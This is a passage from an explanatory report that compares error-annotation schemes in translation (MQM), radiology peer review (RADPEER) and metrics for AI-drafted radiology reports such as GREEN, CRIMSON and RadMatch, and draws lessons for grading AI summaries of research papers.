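When one professional marked an error in the WMT data, another marked something overlapping it about half the time, or a quarter of the time for additions. The models came close to people on major errors and mistranslations but fell well behind on minor errors. People also rarely agreed on which passages had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10 in the WMT data and 0.18 in the web pages. In languages that separate words with spaces, the passages were typically around 140 words long, about the length of a short abstract. A text that long nearly always has some small fault that one annotator marks and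 another doesn't.

Agreement on whole scores was also low. Almaghout and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, and in nearly all of the 70 language pairs it was below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Gemini agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 25 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. The 25 are limited evidence of Gemini's quality, because 20 of them were pairs without English, where agreement between people was especially poor. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, agreement between people was close to zero or negative, while Gemini agreed much better with one round of human annotation than with the other. The most likely explanation is that something was wrong with one of the rounds, and Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models to find such problems.

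High agreement can also mislead. In a third dataset, annotated with ESA, alpha among human annotators was above 0.90 for translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations were in the wrong variety, Modern Standard Arabic, and the annotators consistently followed an instruction to give such texts a score of zero. The models had the same instruction but gave the translations high scores, and their alpha with the human annotators was negative. The humans' near-perfect agreement came mostly from this one easy decision, so it is weak evidence of how well they could find errors in a sound translation.

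The models were also asked for the positions of each error's first and last characters. For every model, at least 80% of the spans had positions that did not match the quoted words, so Almaghout and colleagues had to locate the errors by searching for those words. Anyone who uses a model to check summaries can avoid this problem by asking it to quote each error and using ordinary software to find the quote.

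Newer models can do better. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared several models with professional annotations of 225 test questions machine-translated into nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 for spans, under a stricter matching rule than Almaghout and colleagues used, while the three other language models reached 0.13 to 0.23. GPT-5.2 still found only 44% of the errors the professionals marked. A single professional annotated each language, so the 0.55 cannot be compared with agreement between people. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

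### What carries over to summaries of research

The separation of error type from severity carries over directly, and so do most of the types. An addition corresponds to a fabricated claim, and a mistranslation to a misreading. People also make additions, as the BBC's journalists did. In Freitag and colleagues' data, additions were one of the few error types for which human translators lost more points than machines, perhaps because translators add words to make a sentence read smoothly.

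An under-translation is less specific than its source, as when "grapefruit juice" becomes "fruit juice". In most translated texts, this vagueness is a mild fault. The corresponding error in a research summary is a dropped qualifier, which can make a claim stronger by making it less specific. If a trial found that Drug X lowers blood sugar in people over 65 with type 2 diabetes, a summary that omits the age limit extends the claim to millions of patients the trial did not study. An annotator trained on translations might rate such an error as minor out of habit.

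There is also no good evidence on whether annotators can recognise this type. Freitag and colleagues left over-translation and under-translation out of their list, and the later studies used lists based on theirs. The agreement figures for mistranslation, omission and addition are therefore not direct evidence about dropped qualifiers.

The accuracy branch has no error type for overstated findings. Over-translation is about how specific a word is, not how strong a claim is. If a translator turned "may lower blood sugar" into "lowers blood sugar", an MQM annotator would probably call it a mistranslation. A recommendation to prescribe the drug, if the source had none, would be an addition. Both labels are defensible, but neither shows that the finding is correct and only its strength is wrong.

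Summaries differ from translations most in how much they can omit. A translation has to keep everything except what the client has agreed to leave out, so an annotator can go through the source sentence by sentence and mark whatever is missing. A 200-word summary of a 6,000-word paper has to omit nearly all of it, and almost none of those omissions are errors. MQM's definition of accuracy suggests a way to handle this, because it exempts differences that the client's specifications allow. For summaries, the specification would instead have to list what must be included, such as the main result, the population studied and any caveat that would change how a reader uses the finding. Without such a list, two annotators who disagree about an omission may just have different ideas of what the summary was for.

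## Radiology peer review: the RADPEER scale

A radiologist's report also summarizes, in words, what an image shows, and radiologists review one another's reports. RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR), was by far the most common peer review system in North America, according to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013). A RADPEER reviewer gives one score to a colleague's whole reading of a scan, rather than marking each error separately as an evaluator of translations does.

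Radiologists review colleagues' reports as part of their ordinary work. When reading a new scan, a radiologist often compares it with an earlier one of the same patient, and can then score the colleague's report on the earlier scan. The ACR compiles the scores and returns statistics on each radiologist and practice. Under the ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions*, the software holds back the more serious scores until the head of the practice or a committee has reviewed them, and the committee may change them.

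### What the score measures

The scale has three levels. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the original reading. A score of 2 means the reviewer disagrees but considers the mistake an "understandable miss", and 3 means a radiologist should get the finding right most of the time. The reviewer adds "a" to a 2 or 3 if the mistake is unlikely to matter clinically, and "b" if it is likely to. The examples in the table come from the ACR.

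| | a: unlikely to matter | b: likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2: understandable | Old, healed fracture, visible on only one view | Early lung cancer on a chest CT, noticeable only in retrospect |
| 3: should usually be right | 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI | Skin fold mistaken for a collapsed lung in a newborn, who then had a chest tube inserted |

The number depends on how excusable the mistake was, and only the letter reflects its consequences, so a missed lung cancer can score 2 while a missed bone cyst scores 3. Neither shows the type of error, because the same scores cover both missed findings and "overcalls", in which a radiologist reports a problem that is not there.

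The original 2002 scale had four levels and no letters. Level 3 was for a diagnosis that a radiologist should usually make, and level 4 for one that should almost always be made. In 2009 the ACR added the letters to mark clinical significance. Until then, an understandable miss got the same score whether it was a cancer or a healed fracture. The 2016 revision, described by Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues in *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*, removed level 4, so reviewers no longer have to choose between "usually" and "almost always". Torres, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *CAR Peer Learning Guide*, describe the ACR's changes as steps towards a system in which radiologists learn from one another.

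### Failures to see and failures to interpret

*Auditing Radiology Reports*, a trade journal article, describes three ways to classify discrepancies: by difficulty, as RADPEER does, by clinical impact, and by cause.

Radiologists classically divide errors by cause into perceptual and cognitive errors. In a perceptual error, the radiologist misses an abnormality that is in the image. In a cognitive error, the radiologist sees the abnormality but draws the wrong conclusion. The radiologists Kim and Mansfield use this division in a classification that also covers technical limitations and poor communication or follow-up.

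*Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* used both systems. A reviewer who knew where each patient's tumour had eventually appeared reviewed the earlier scans and gave each report a RADPEER score. For every score of 2 or 3, the reviewer then looked for an explanation in Kim and Mansfield's list, because the score does not record the cause of an error. A report could score 2b whether the radiologist overlooked a faint tumour or saw one but mistook it for inflammation.

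The ACR also records the reason for a discrepancy separately from its score. The *Radpeer Data Dictionary* has an optional field for the reason (interpretation, perception or communication), which applies only to scores of 2b and above.

A radiologist under-reads a scan by missing or playing down an abnormality, and over-reads it by reporting one that isn't there. Over-reading is usually a failure to interpret, because the radiologist has seen something and misjudged it, as with the newborn's skin fold. Under-reading can be a failure to see or a failure to interpret. If a report doesn't mention a tumour, a reviewer cannot tell from the text whether the radiologist overlooked it or saw it and dismissed it.

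Missed findings seem to be much more common than overcalls. When O'Keeffe and colleagues tried RADPEER-style scoring in Canadian outpatient clinics, 10 of the 12 discrepancies reviewers found were missed findings. One was an overcall, in which a radiologist had described a normal part of a kidney as a cyst, and the other was an error in the patient's history.

The causes of errors are just as hard to identify in a model's summary. The drug X summary reported an uncertain result on hospital admissions as "no effect". An annotator can see that this differs from the paper, but not whether the model failed to use the passage about the trial's size or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Error types for summaries therefore have to describe how the summary differs from the paper without assuming a cause.

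### How far reviewers agree

Bender and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, tested whether radiologists give the same mistake the same score. They gave 21 specialists 25 cases with recorded discrepancies from their own quality database. The specialists saw the images, the reason for each scan and a description of the discrepancy, but not the original reports or the names of the original radiologists. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale, which then had four levels.

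Scores of 3 and 4 normally led to a further review, so Bender and colleagues also reduced the scale to two levels, separating those scores from the lower ones. Kappa rose only to 0.20. The 2016 revision probably did little for consistency, because this two-level scale had already merged levels 3 and 4.

In 20 of the 25 cases, the raters disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. One dissenter among the 21 raters is enough to produce a disagreement, so this count can be high even when most raters agree. If each rater had a 7% chance of finding no discrepancy in any given case, at least one would do so in 78% of cases (1 − 0.93²¹). The kappa values are better evidence of how inconsistent the scores were.

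Mucci and colleagues (2013) found similarly poor agreement in the UK, where radiology departments hold regular meetings about discrepancies. At six meetings, groups of 11 to 16 radiologists scored a total of 161 events on a scale from "no error" to "major error", with a mean kappa of 0.17. They were not using RADPEER, so its wording cannot fully explain poor agreement.

Scores in routine use also seem to depend on the reviewer. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite an institution where individual radiologists gave a score of 2 between 0% and 7.3% of the time, although differences in the cases may explain some of that range. They also cite a study in which reviewers criticised a report in their comments but still gave it a 1. In another study, cited by Torres and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to report a discrepancy in the weeks after receiving a discrepancy report themselves.

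### The effect of testing only disputed cases

One objection to these studies is that they used only cases somebody had already disputed. In everyday review, nearly all readings are uncontroversial; O'Keeffe and colleagues' reviewers agreed with the original report in 99.1% of cases. Excluding the cases on which reviewers easily agree lowers kappa.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Two reviewers sort 100 disputed cases into "serious" and "not serious". Each calls half of them serious, and they disagree on 40. The sample then grows by either 100 or 900 sound cases, all of which both reviewers call "not serious".

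| Sample | Both "serious" | Both "not serious" | Disagreements | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 disputed cases | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| With 100 sound cases | 30 | 130 | 40 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| With 900 sound cases | 30 | 930 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The objection is right about kappa, which nearly triples even though the reviewers' ratings of the disputed cases stay the same. But when one reviewer calls a case serious, the other still agrees only three times in five. Practices also need the scores mainly for disputed cases, so testing reviewers on those cases is reasonable.

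Real studies with more ordinary samples do report higher kappa values. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored the discrepancies between specialists' second opinions and the original reports, with a kappa of 0.67. About two thirds of the 70 cases had no discrepancy, which probably raised kappa. The radiologists were also judging scans for a single disease, which is easier than scoring a varied set of mistakes.

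In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) found that radiologists agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether randomly chosen scans showed a clinically relevant finding. These radiologists were reading scans, not grading colleagues' readings. Grading may well be harder, but the study's sample differs too much from that of Bender and colleagues for a comparison to prove it.

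Radiologists also often have no confirmed diagnosis to check a reading against. A common definition, given by Brady (2017), is that an interpretive error is a reading that deviates substantially from the consensus of one's peers. If the peers are split, this definition can't be used to decide whether a reading is an error, and there is often no tissue sample to settle it. Someone who checks a summary has the paper, which should make it easier to agree on whether there is an error.

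### From scores to peer learning

Bender and colleagues concluded that radiologists' ratings of one another's discrepancies were unreliable and subjective. Eight years later, Larson, Broder and colleagues wrote in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2020) that nobody had shown that scored review validly measures radiologists' performance or meaningfully affects it. They describe an alternative called peer learning, in which radiologists review one another's work to give feedback and teach. Programmes typically collect instructive cases, including impressive catches, and discuss them without naming the radiologist.

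Unreliable scores were one reason for the change. Another was that many radiologists saw scored review as punitive or a waste of time. Radiology Business covered a survey of RADPEER users in which 31% said their practices under-reported significant discrepancies. Possible retribution was one of the reasons.

Scoring random cases also taught radiologists little. Torres and colleagues cite a study in which 97.4% of 1,690 randomly selected cases scored 1 and none scored above 2. Of 190 cases that were not randomly selected, 68% scored 3 or 4. Selected cases are more useful for studying errors, but they cannot show how often errors occur. Likewise, a collection of striking failures in AI summaries can help someone define error types, but estimating a model's error rate requires a random sample.

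Professional bodies now mostly advise against scores. The Canadian guide by Torres and colleagues, which the Canadian Association of Radiologists reaffirmed in October 2025, no longer recommends scoring under peer learning. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists advised against scoring for learning meetings in its *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020), saying that scoring is judgemental, adds nothing to learning and can feed a culture of blame.

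A draft of the new edition, the RCR's *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), went out for consultation. It would let a meeting classify a case as an error, discrepancy, near miss, "good spot" or AI event, but not score or grade it. Hospitals would assess harm to the patient in a separate process.

Peer learning is already widespread. In *The Value of Peer Learning for Radiologists Across the Globe*, a 2025 article from the Radiological Society of North America, a British radiologist says 97% of UK hospitals hold learning meetings. The article also reports a survey of over a thousand ACR members in which 53% said they used peer learning. The ACR has kept peer review, however. On its *RADPEER* web page, it announced that RADPEER QI, which combines peer review with peer learning, would replace RADPEER in summer 2026.

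### Grading a summary

People who compare language models need numbers, so they cannot stop grading, but they can avoid combining several judgements in one number. On RADPEER's scale, the drug X summary's "no effect" on admissions might score 2, since people often mistake an inconclusive result for a negative one. The invented trial dates might score 3, because nothing in the paper could excuse them. Yet the dates are nearly harmless, while the claim about admissions could affect treatment. How excusable an error is matters when judging or training a person, but not to a reader whom the summary has misled.

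Researchers have already graded models on a scale that mixes these judgements. In *Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation*, two radiologists rated summaries from three models on a five-point scale called RADPEER, which differs from the ACR's scale of the same name. A 5 meant complete agreement. A 2 meant a discrepancy unlikely to affect the patient's management, while a 3 meant a minor discrepancy "with clinical impact". An error that mattered to the patient could therefore get a better score than one that didn't. The older model had a median score of 2 and the two new ones a median of 3, so the reported improvement is between two scores whose order is unclear.

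None of these studies compared a combined grade with separate ones, so they do not prove that combining judgements causes the disagreement. Annotators can still disagree when the questions are separate, as the translation annotators did over severity, but their answers then show what they disagree about. If one annotator gives a summary a 2 and another gives it a 3, they may differ over whether it contains an error, how excusable the error is or how much harm it could do. With separate labels for error type and severity, the evaluator can see which definition needs work.

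## AI-written radiology reports: errors graded one by one

Unlike RADPEER reviewers, researchers who test AI-drafted radiology reports usually want to know which statements are wrong. They compare each draft, finding by finding, with a radiologist's report on the same scan. A finding is a single observation, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) or "no fracture". The radiologist's report, called the reference, is what the draft is checked against, as a research summary is checked against the paper.

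Radiologists don't write down everything they see, so an AI draft may mention a catheter that is visible in the image but missing from the radiologist's reference report. The comparison then counts the catheter as an unsupported finding. Like checking a summary against its paper, this measures whether the draft is faithful to the reference, not whether it is true.

### Six categories of error

Many later studies rely on a test set called ReXVal, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. It has 50 chest X-ray studies with four draft reports each. The researchers took the drafts from other patients' reports instead of generating them with AI, choosing those most similar to the reference report according to four automatic measures. Six radiologists sorted the errors in each draft into six categories and counted clinically significant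 and insignificant errors separately.

| ReXVal category | Closest term for a summary |
|---|---|
| False finding | Fabricated claim |
| Missing finding | Omission |
| Wrong location | Misreading |
| Wrong severity of the disease | Misreading |
| Comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make | Fabricated claim |
| Missing comparison that describes a change | Omission |

None of the error categories covers hedges. If the reference has "possible pneumonia" and the draft has "pneumonia", a radiologist has to put the error in a category meant for something else or leave it out.

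Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to sort errors into the same six categories. GREEN also turns the result into a score:

GREEN score = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A draft with three matched findings and one significant error scores 3 / 4 = 0.75. Every significant error counts the same, whether the draft missed a collapsed lung or a nodule that needs another scan in a year.

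### CRIMSON: a weight for each finding

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two levels of significance with four. It uses a language model (GPT-5.2) to extract the abnormal findings from both reports and give each a weight.

| Weight | Kind of finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air that collapses a lung and presses on the heart) |
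| 0.5 | Not urgent, but affects treatment | Lung nodule |
| 0.25 | Hardly affects treatment, but worth recording | Extra rib at the base of the neck |
| 0 | Expected or harmless | Wear in the spine |

The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old, in whom it is unusual.

A finding counts as false if it appears only in the draft, and as missing if it appears only in the reference. When a finding appears in both, the model checks eight attributes: location, severity or extent, shape and appearance, measurements, certainty, under-interpretation, over-interpretation and change over time. An attribute error has a penalty of 0.5 if it could alter treatment and no penalty otherwise. For example, naming the wrong lung is significant, but writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe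 is negligible.

The score starts from the credit for each matched finding:

credit = weight × weight / (weight + attribute penalties)

score = (total credit − total weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference's findings

If the result is negative, the score becomes −A / (1 + A), where A is the amount by which the weight of the false findings exceeds the credit. This keeps the score above −1. When the reference contains no abnormal finding with any weight, a draft that adds none scores 1.

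Suppose the reference reports a tension pneumothorax on the left and nothing else.

| Draft | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax on the wrong side | 1 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| Wrong side, plus a false finding of weight 0.5 | 0.67 − 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Nothing abnormal | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| Only the false finding | −0.5 / (1 + 0.5) | −0.33 |

A normal report scores zero. Baharoon and colleagues assume that, without an AI draft, a radiologist would start from a normal template and add the abnormal findings, so a draft with a negative score probably takes more work to correct than the template.

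The same assumption explains why a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side still scores 0.67. A radiologist who checks the draft against the image will look for the pneumothorax and find it on the other side. For a doctor who acts on the draft without looking at the image, the wrong side could be worse than no report at all. Most people who read a summary of a paper never open the paper, so they are more like that doctor, and CRIMSON's partial credit would be too generous for the summaries they read.

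An attribute error also removes a larger share of the credit when the finding is less important. An urgent finding loses a third of its credit, one of weight 0.5 loses half, and one of weight 0.25 loses two thirds. The urgent finding still loses the most in absolute terms (0.33, against 0.25 and 0.17).

Different mistakes can produce the same score. A draft that reports the pneumothorax correctly but includes an invented second urgent finding scores (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, the same as the draft that reports nothing. Telling fabrication from omission therefore requires the list of errors behind the score.

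#### Do the weights help?

Baharoon and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare several versions of their measure, CRIMSON, with the radiologists' counts of significant errors in ReXVal. They analysed the drafts in four groups of 50. A plain count of the errors CRIMSON found reached a tau of 0.72 to 0.74, and a weighted count reached 0.77 to 0.80. The weights seem to help a little, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. The final score had a lower tau than either count, at 0.61 to 0.71.

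Tests by other researchers have been less favourable to CRIMSON. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) ran both methods with three language models on two other sets of reports. In all six comparisons, CRIMSON agreed with experts less than GREEN did. With GPT-4.1 mini, for example, tau was 0.26 for CRIMSON and 0.33 for GREEN on chest X-rays, and 0.22 and 0.42 on a set covering nine kinds of imaging. CRIMSON's rules were written for chest X-rays, which may explain its lower agreement on the mixed set but not on the chest X-rays. CRIMSON was built on a different model from these three, so the choice of model may also have mattered.

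### RadMatch: match first, then grade

CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down. But when a doctor orders a scan to look for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), the most important sentence in the report may be "no pulmonary embolism". CRIMSON doesn't count leaving that sentence out as an error, even though the omission leaves the doctor's question unanswered.

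Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, present a method that includes normal findings. It has three stages:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each report separately and splits it into findings. It records whether each finding is normal or abnormal, and assigns it to one of four tiers: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. **Matching.** The model pairs findings in the draft with findings in the reference that concern the same thing, even if they contradict each other.
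3. **Grading.** Fixed rules and the model compare each pair on ten attributes, among them location, diagnosis, certainty and size. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care and minor otherwise.

Each match and each unmatched finding then gets one of five verdicts. A match is correct if the two findings don't differ, partial if they have only minor differences, and incorrect if they have a major one. A finding that appears only in the reference is missing, and one that appears only in the draft is spurious. The verdicts come from a 1993 contest for systems that extracted information from text.

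The table shows an example from Corbière and colleagues, in which the doctor had asked for a scan to rule out an embolism.

| Reference | Draft | Verdict | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | (missing) | Missing | Critical |
| Moderate pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | No pulmonary edema | Incorrect | Urgent |
| (nothing) | Pneumonia in the right middle lobe | Spurious | Urgent |
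| Moderate pleural effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Partial | Notable |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | Correct | Notable |
| Stable wear in the spine | Worsening wear in the spine | Incorrect | Routine |

Partial matches do not count as errors, so the draft has four errors. Three are significant. The error about the spine is not, because it concerns a routine finding. RadMatch's main result is the number of significant errors, which correct findings do not reduce.

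#### Why matching comes first

The draft says "no pulmonary edema", but the reference reports edema. An evaluator who checked each report against the other without first matching their statements would record two errors, because the reference's edema is missing from the draft and the draft's denial has no support in the reference. RadMatch matches the two statements first, so it records one error, a reversed finding. It also records a single error when a draft puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side, which would otherwise count as one missed pneumothorax and one invented one.

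The same double counting can happen with a summary of a paper. The drug X summary makes one error when it reports the trial's inconclusive result on hospital admissions as "no effect", but an annotator might record it twice, first as a fabricated finding and later as an omission of the inconclusive result.

Matching findings can also be difficult. If the reference reports a shadow in each lung and the draft reports only the left one, RadMatch must match the draft's shadow to the left one in the reference and count the right one as missing, rather than match it to the right one and count a wrong location. Corbière and colleagues also had a language model review the 20 ReXVal drafts on which RadMatch and the radiologists differed most. In four drafts, RadMatch had split one clinical judgement into several findings and counted too many errors. In three, it had accepted a wrong description as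 a partial match and counted too few.

#### Severity belongs to the finding

MQM annotators judge the severity of each error as they mark it, whereas RadMatch assigns a tier to every finding before it compares the reports. Each error then takes the highest tier among the findings it involves. For example, "No pulmonary edema" is a routine finding, but if it contradicts an urgent finding of edema in the other report, the error is urgent. An invented finding has no counterpart in the other report, so the error takes that finding's tier.

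The grade therefore accounts for importance twice. The tier reflects what is at stake, and the attribute grade reflects whether this particular difference would change the patient's care. In the example, the right effusion is notable, but its reported size is wrong by only one step, so the error is minor and does not count.

The doctor's question can raise the tier of a normal finding. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical in the example because the doctor asked about an embolism, but leaving it out of the report on a routine scan would not count as an error. A similar rule could apply to summaries of research, where leaving out a result would be an error if the reader had asked about it or the study had been designed to test it.

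#### Hedges and over-interpretation

RadMatch grades certainty on a scale that runs down from "consistent with" through "probably", "possibly", "less likely" and "unlikely" to a plain denial. A difference of one step between the draft and the reference is a minor error, and a difference of two or more is a major one. A statement without a hedge counts as the top step, so a draft that reports "possible rib fracture" where the reference has "rib fracture" makes a major error. On a critical finding, any hedge that the reference doesn't have makes the match incorrect.

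A hedge can also apply to the cause of a finding rather than the finding itself. In "pleural effusion, likely due to heart failure", only the cause is in doubt, and RadMatch's instructions treat the effusion as definite. Research papers can also hedge either a finding or its cause. For example, researchers may be sure that blood sugar fell in a trial but unsure why. An annotator checking whether a summary kept the hedge has to identify which part of the sentence it applied to.

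Over-interpretation is a different error, in which the draft adds a diagnosis the reference doesn't make, such as "liver metastasis" where the reference has "indeterminate liver lesion". CRIMSON labels certainty and over-interpretation separately, while RadMatch puts over-interpretation under diagnosis. In a research summary, the certainty error would be a dropped hedge and over-interpretation would be an overstated finding.

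### Agreeing that an error exists, and that it matters

To test RadMatch on longer reports, Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT from 100 CT scans, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis. For each scan, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the radiologist's report three times and planted up to seven errors in each version, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists from a group of four independently compared each of the 300 drafts with the original report, without knowing which errors had been planted. They marked every error they found and judged whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

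In 600 reads, the radiologists marked 1,582 errors. They were good at finding errors and rarely marked any that weren't there, with only three marked in 32 reads of the 16 drafts without planted errors. They rated just 29% of the errors significant. Unsupported findings made up 57% of the errors, and the radiologists considered 71% of these insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign.

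Test designers who plant errors in a summary cannot also decide how serious those errors are, because they may consider an invented result serious when every doctor who reads it thinks it harmless.

The two radiologists who read a draft also agreed much better on how many errors it had than on how many were significant.

| What the radiologists counted | Agreement (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|
| All errors | 0.69 |
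| Significant errors | 0.40 |
| Unsupported findings | 0.82 |
| Missing findings | 0.66 |
| Errors of certainty | 0.59 |

If a draft adds a small liver lesion, both radiologists can see that the reference doesn't mention one, because they have the two reports side by side. But they may disagree about whether the error matters, because one assumes that nobody will act on it while the other expects the patient to be called back for another scan.

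Low counts may explain part of the gap. The radiologists marked 2.64 errors per read but only 0.77 significant ones, so one disputed significant error can easily change the order of two drafts. The planted errors also made the total easier to agree on, since a draft with seven errors is plainly worse than a draft with none. Tau measures only whether the radiologists' counts put the drafts in the same order, so it could be perfect even if they had marked completely different errors.

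In two chest X-ray datasets, radiologists did not fully agree on significant errors. In RadPref, which Baharoon and colleagues made to test CRIMSON, agreement among three radiologists was 0.89 on total errors and 0.77 on significant ones. In ReXVal, radiologists found an average of 1.17 significant errors per draft, but Ostmeier and colleagues calculated that two radiologists' counts for the same draft differed by 0.83 on average. The difference ranged from 0.5 for the closest pair of radiologists to 1.4 for the furthest apart.

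By contrast, annotators of news summaries and RADPEER-style reviewers often disagreed about whether there was an error at all. Planted errors may be easier to see because someone designed them to depart clearly from the reference. Errors that models make on their own can be vaguer, so the 0.69 figure may be too optimistic for ordinary drafts.

The radiologists agreed considerably more on unsupported findings than on errors of certainty, which suggests that fabricated claims are easier to annotate consistently than altered hedges. However, errors of certainty made up only 14% of the total, so the agreement figure for them is less stable.

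### What radiologists changed in RadMatch's decisions

Corbière and colleagues also had three radiologists review RadMatch's decisions on 60 scans, with drafts from 13 AI systems and some normal templates. Each radiologist reviewed 20 scans and could confirm or correct every match and error, 1,091 items in all.

The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors RadMatch counted were errors. They again disagreed most about significance. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch rated significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They raised only 10 insignificant errors to significant, so RadMatch tends to overrate the significance of errors.

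These figures probably overstate RadMatch's performance. The radiologists saw its decisions before making their own, which may have caused the anchoring that Riley and colleagues measured in translators. Only one radiologist reviewed each scan, so we also cannot tell how many of the 25 lowered calls were RadMatch's mistakes and how many a second radiologist would have kept.

RadMatch's instructions for judging significance include size limits for many kinds of finding. For example, a lung nodule under 6 mm on a CT scan is normally routine, and a larger one is notable. Radiologists still changed a quarter of its "significant" ratings. The radiologists who annotated MetricEval-BodyCT used a broader question, whether an error would change treatment or follow-up. A natural next experiment would give two groups of annotators the same errors but show the size limits to only one group.

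### One question to a model does about as well

RadMatch needs several calls to a language model for every pair of reports. Corbière and colleagues compared it with a single call, in which they gave the same model (Gemma 4 31B) both reports and asked for the number of clinically significant errors. Splitting reports into findings, as RadMatch does, did not by itself improve agreement with radiologists. On ReXVal, agreement with the radiologists' total error counts was 0.81 for the single call and 0.79 for RadMatch. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the single call scored 0.42 and RadMatch 0.45 for significant errors, but the single call was clearly better for total errors, at 0.66 against 0.53.

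But tau ignores the size of the counts, and the averages show that the single call often answered a different question from the one in its instructions. (RadEvalExpert is another set of chest X-ray reports, with 624 drafts written by three AI systems.)

| Errors per draft | Radiologists: all | Radiologists: significant | Single call: significant | RadMatch: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.64 | 1.17 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
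| RadPref | 2.64 | 1.36 | 2.29 | 1.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 2.64 | 0.77 | 2.40 | 1.15 |
| RadEvalExpert | 4.67 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 2.18 |

On the first three sets, the single call's count of "significant" errors was closer to the radiologists' count of all errors than to their count of significant ones. On MetricEval-BodyCT, it followed the insignificant errors (0.46) as closely as the significant ones (0.42), while RadMatch's count followed the significant errors (0.45) much more closely than the insignificant ones (0.17). RadEvalExpert was an exception. RadMatch found little more than half of the significant errors there, and the single call's count was closer to the radiologists'.

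A single call is therefore good enough for ranking drafts by number of errors, but it is poor at counting the errors that matter, and nobody can check the number it returns. With RadMatch, a radiologist who doubts the count can look up the pair of findings behind each error and overrule it.

Newer models may not improve agreement with radiologists much. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Seven of them scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on the significant errors of MetricEval-BodyCT, and the eighth, a small medical model, scored far lower. The seven agreed with the radiologists at least as well as the radiologists agreed with each other, but the radiologists' own agreement was only 0.40. Even a better model cannot agree closely with two radiologists who disagree.

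A measure's high agreement with radiologists is also weak evidence if the test set is easy. On ReXVal, the number of words in a draft correlates with the radiologists' error counts (tau 0.59) almost as strongly as GREEN's score (0.62) or CRIMSON's (0.65) in the same comparison. Longer drafts in ReXVal contain more errors, so a measure can do well without recognising many of them. In MetricEval-BodyCT, where Corbière and colleagues kept length balanced, word count has a tau of only 0.02.

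#### Missed and invented findings need separate counts

Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to test 13 systems that write reports on CT scans. For comparison, they also scored a template that gave every patient the same normal report. Across four datasets, 38 of the 41 combinations of system and dataset had significantly more errors than the template, and two had fewer.

The template misses nearly every abnormality but invents almost nothing. Most systems found few abnormalities and reported more unsupported findings than correct ones. One of them, Merlin, reported that the uterus had been removed in 86% of the abdominal scans whose reference described a prostate. Such a system makes more errors in total than the template, and counting missed and unsupported findings separately shows that the unsupported ones account for the difference.

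The result also shows the danger of counting only one kind of error. If evaluators counted only fabrications, an empty report would get a perfect score. A test of summaries that ignores omissions will likewise favour short, uninformative ones, because a model can avoid fabricating claims by writing almost nothing.

### From scans to medical text

In *MedVAL-Bench*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to text that language models had written from other text. Twelve physicians checked 840 outputs against their inputs. The six tasks included turning a radiologist's findings into a short conclusion, simplifying that conclusion for patients, and writing a clinical note from a conversation. Checking an output against its input is closer to checking a summary against a paper than comparing two reports on one scan is.

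Their list of errors includes several types that the six ReXVal categories lack. "Missing context" means leaving out details that a reader needs to interpret a claim, so it covers many dropped qualifiers. "Overstating intensity" and "understating intensity" mean exaggerating or downplaying urgency, severity or confidence. Another type covers recommendations that go beyond the input. The physicians then graded the risk of the whole output from 1 (safe without review) to 4 (unsafe, needs rewriting).

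Error type and risk are judged separately, but the risk grade applies to the whole output. If an output invents a diagnosis and drops a hedge, readers can't tell from the grade which error made it dangerous. The dataset also can't show how often models make these errors on their own, because Aali and colleagues instructed the models to introduce errors at randomly chosen risk levels.

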